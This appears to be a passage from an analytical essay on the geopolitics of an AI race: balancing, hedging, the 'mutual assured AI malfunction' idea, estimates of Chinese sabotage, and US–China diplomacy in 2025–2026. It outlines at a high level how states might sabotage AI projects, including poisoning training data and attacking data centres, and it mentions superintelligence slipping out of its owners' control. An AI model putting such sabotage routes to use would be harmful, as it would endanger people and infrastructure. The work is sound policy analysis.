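Some advocates of an American lead openly rely on profit to win other states' support. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Amodei's plan has the democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. This is an offer to bandwagon in Schweller's sense. But a supplier can cut off an AI service within minutes, whereas a country that has bought a fighter aircraft can usually fly it for a while without spare parts. Governments that depended on such a service would therefore have a reason to want an alternative. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek already provide one by publishing models that anyone with enough chips can run.

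Domestic politics is probably less of an obstacle to competing in AI than to rearming. A government that wants more tanks has to persuade voters that there is a threat, but it can justify spending on data centres as a way to create growth. This makes other states more likely to respond, but it also makes balancing harder to identify, because many of the data centres would exist even if no government feared the United States.

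China's leaders could also misjudge how fast AI is improving. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they may discover the danger late and abruptly. A Chinese leader who concluded that only months remained might want to fight at once, as Moltke did in 1914.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in most ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, which a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. Aschenbrenner expected a strategic monopoly. He imagined AI finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles while millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaged the enemy's nuclear forces. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably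 leave dozens of warheads usable, since a country can disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks.

Delaney's view seems more plausible for the first years of a lead, because the attacker would still need near-perfect success while its rivals added and dispersed warheads. If so, Russia and China could feel fairly secure against invasion and still lose influence almost everywhere else. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would have no comparable safeguard.

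### Does AI resemble land power or sea power?

Levy and Thompson's leading sea powers rarely faced coalitions. A country that leads mainly by selling AI is like them in wanting customers more than territory. Its rivals may lose money and influence, but not their independence.

AI could also do harm inside other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. AI might also read a cabinet's messages or send each voter tailored propaganda. An ocean doesn't protect against any of this, and a government could lose control of its own policy without being invaded. In this respect, a decisive AI lead looks more like the land power that provoked coalitions.

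The AI leader's intentions would also be hard to see. Neighbours can watch an army gather near their border, but a company could use the same data centre to sell tax software or to break into a tax ministry, and other states would have to guess which it was doing. They may therefore fear a leader that only wants to sell to them, or trust one that wants much more.

Cyberattacks have so far been a poor substitute for armies. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that they have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to use its most effective attacks. Victims can also repair a network, whereas an army holds territory until another army drives it out.

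Intrusion alone has not broken alliances either. In 2013 Germany learned that American intelligence had apparently monitored Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel protested, but Germany stayed in NATO and continued to share intelligence with the United States. Spying on an ally is much less serious than controlling its government, so AI would probably provoke a coalition only if states saw the leader use it to coerce or overthrow one of their governments, and by then the lead might already be established.

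### Sabotage instead of a coalition

Hendrycks, an AI researcher, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a leading state's superintelligence would endanger its rivals' survival whether that state controlled it or lost control of it. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project rather than wait, and they expect fear of sabotage to deter states from trying to get far ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

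The sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A country could try to protect its project by building it underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike before it was finished.

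On this argument, rivals do not need to organise a coalition, because a single country can carry out sabotage. If three rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of acting, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will. If stopping the project required all three to act, the chance that all three would is only 0.8 per cent.

The calculation overstates the chance of sabotage, because the three decisions would not be independent. Each rival would rather let another one risk American retaliation, so buck-passing could recur. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot compete in AI itself. China might then wait for Russia to act, while Russia might leave the attack to China, judging that China has more to lose.

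Sabotage is not balancing by the usual definition, because it weakens the leader without making the saboteur stronger. A country that built up a large force of hackers to carry out sabotage would be balancing internally, but neither the buildup nor the sabotage would appear in a count of alliances.

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He thinks China would then be about 60 per cent likely to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. He also gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

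On the same estimates, there is a 58 per cent chance that China would not delay the United States significantly, either because it did not expect disaster (30 per cent) or because it expected disaster and still did not act effectively (28 per cent). The chance that China would act and the United States would refuse to back down is about 17 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can take sabotage seriously and still think acquiescence more likely than not.

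Delaney gives several reasons why China might not act. China may fear retaliation for attacking American soil, or expect to catch up by copying. The United States could also expand its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. This last reason is the strongest objection to the analogy with nuclear deterrence, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a data centre has become too dangerous, while everyone knows when a missile has destroyed a city. A vague threat can still deter, as Delaney says, but it makes mistakes more likely.

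Katzke and Futerman are more worried that a race would lead to war. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if, as those who want the United States to race assume, superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. If China expects an American project to end China's ability to retaliate, it has a reason to attack first while a limited war is still possible.

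In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know about its progress, or think they can win the race themselves. The first condition removes the reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would be so large. The third condition requires a race so close that the United States would have no spare time to make its systems safe. They also think gradual progress would spread to other countries before anyone gained a decisive lead, so only a very sudden jump could produce one.

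Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation makes sense even for selfish states. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race between them is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. If it were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. Inspections could raise that confidence, which is why they want an agreement that both sides can verify.

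### Would superiority bring control?

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that being first would matter as much as either side of this argument assumes. Opponents adapt in war, as Russia and Ukraine have done by answering each other's drones with jamming and netting. Even a perfect strategist can't get through a well-prepared defence without losses, and an army using AI would still have to replace the equipment it lost. He thinks leaders who understood these limits would have little reason to launch a preventive war over AI.

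He adds that military victory does not settle who governs afterwards. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military strength. Mateusz makes a similar point about AI, warning that a race could end with one side "merely much more powerful". The United States might then be sure to win a war but still suffer heavy losses, so it would have to keep bargaining.

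AI might help an occupier in ways that better tanks did not, for instance by monitoring a whole population. But at the ratio of troops to population used in Iraq, occupying China would take 8 million troops. Even if AI cut that by nine-tenths, it would still take 800,000, more than half of the American active-duty force.

A dominant state can sometimes get its way without occupying a country. Rome made Antiochus leave Egypt by threatening him, and a state that could switch off another's power grid might win concessions on trade or a disputed border. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state prevail from one that lets it prevail with almost no losses. A state with only the first kind could probably enforce limited demands but would hesitate to try to replace the Chinese government. Other states would then still have something to bargain with, and less reason to risk everything to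 stop it.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

So far, governments have responded to an AI race in which the size of the lead is uncertain. Their conduct shows how they behave while catching up still looks possible, but not how any of them would respond to a decisive lead.

Segal writes that in 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. Many states have started their own AI programmes. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states want their own chips, data centres or energy supplies so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. In February 2025, for example, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI.

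Most of this is not balancing by Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, because these governments would want an AI industry for the sake of growth even if the United States had no army. Paying extra for a domestic supplier in case Washington cuts off access is hedging. Segal doubts that such countries can ever catch up if AI learns to improve itself. In that case, their spending would have bought some independence in daily business but not the ability to resist a decisive lead.

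At the same time, Washington has organised its partners. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. By June 2026 more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that protecting these technologies is essential to their security (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. NDTV reported in *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within days.

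The declaration's use of "super intelligence" does not mean that its signatories foresee a decisive lead. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that Donald Trump renamed AI by executive order and that his officials now use the new term for all AI.

India and the United Arab Emirates signed although both belong to BRICS, and Singapore signed although it has long avoided choosing between the United States and China. The prospect of profiting from access explains this well, since all three want American chips and investment. But the group also aims to reduce its members' dependence on China, so India in particular may be using it to balance against a neighbour.

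Access can also shrink quickly. The day after Singapore signed, the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. China threatened countermeasures.

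American companies have restricted access to their models as well. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from connecting to its models in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. If Monteiro is right that states build up their forces when the strongest power holds back their growth, such measures should make China compete harder. They might also slow China down enough to matter. So far it is difficult to tell which effect is larger.

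China has proposed new institutions instead of a rival alliance. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The proposal appeals to poorer countries that fear being left out. It would be a form of soft balancing if the organisation's rules limited what the United States could do with its lead. But the organisation could not bind non-members, and in November 2026 Trump told the same forum that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. For now the proposal looks more like a bid to influence other countries' rules.

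In September 2026, China and the United States also announced an AI dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said it would let them compare ways of testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). An alert could stop one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage, which matters a great deal if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how rivals will behave.

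After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said Xi urged cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither statement limits the capabilities of either country's models or provides for inspections, and Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead. The two governments have therefore made the race somewhat safer without agreeing to slow it, which falls well short of what Katzke and Futerman propose.

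China's purchases suggest it does not expect the AI race to end soon. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best chips the American company Nvidia may sell them, because China wants to develop its own. A government that feared a decisive American lead within a year or two would probably buy every chip it could. Beijing may also distrust the hardware, since in July 2025 it questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and remote shutdown features in an earlier chip. Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once there is something better. That would keep China a fairly constant distance behind, and whether China accepts this may depend on how fast AI improves in the meantime.
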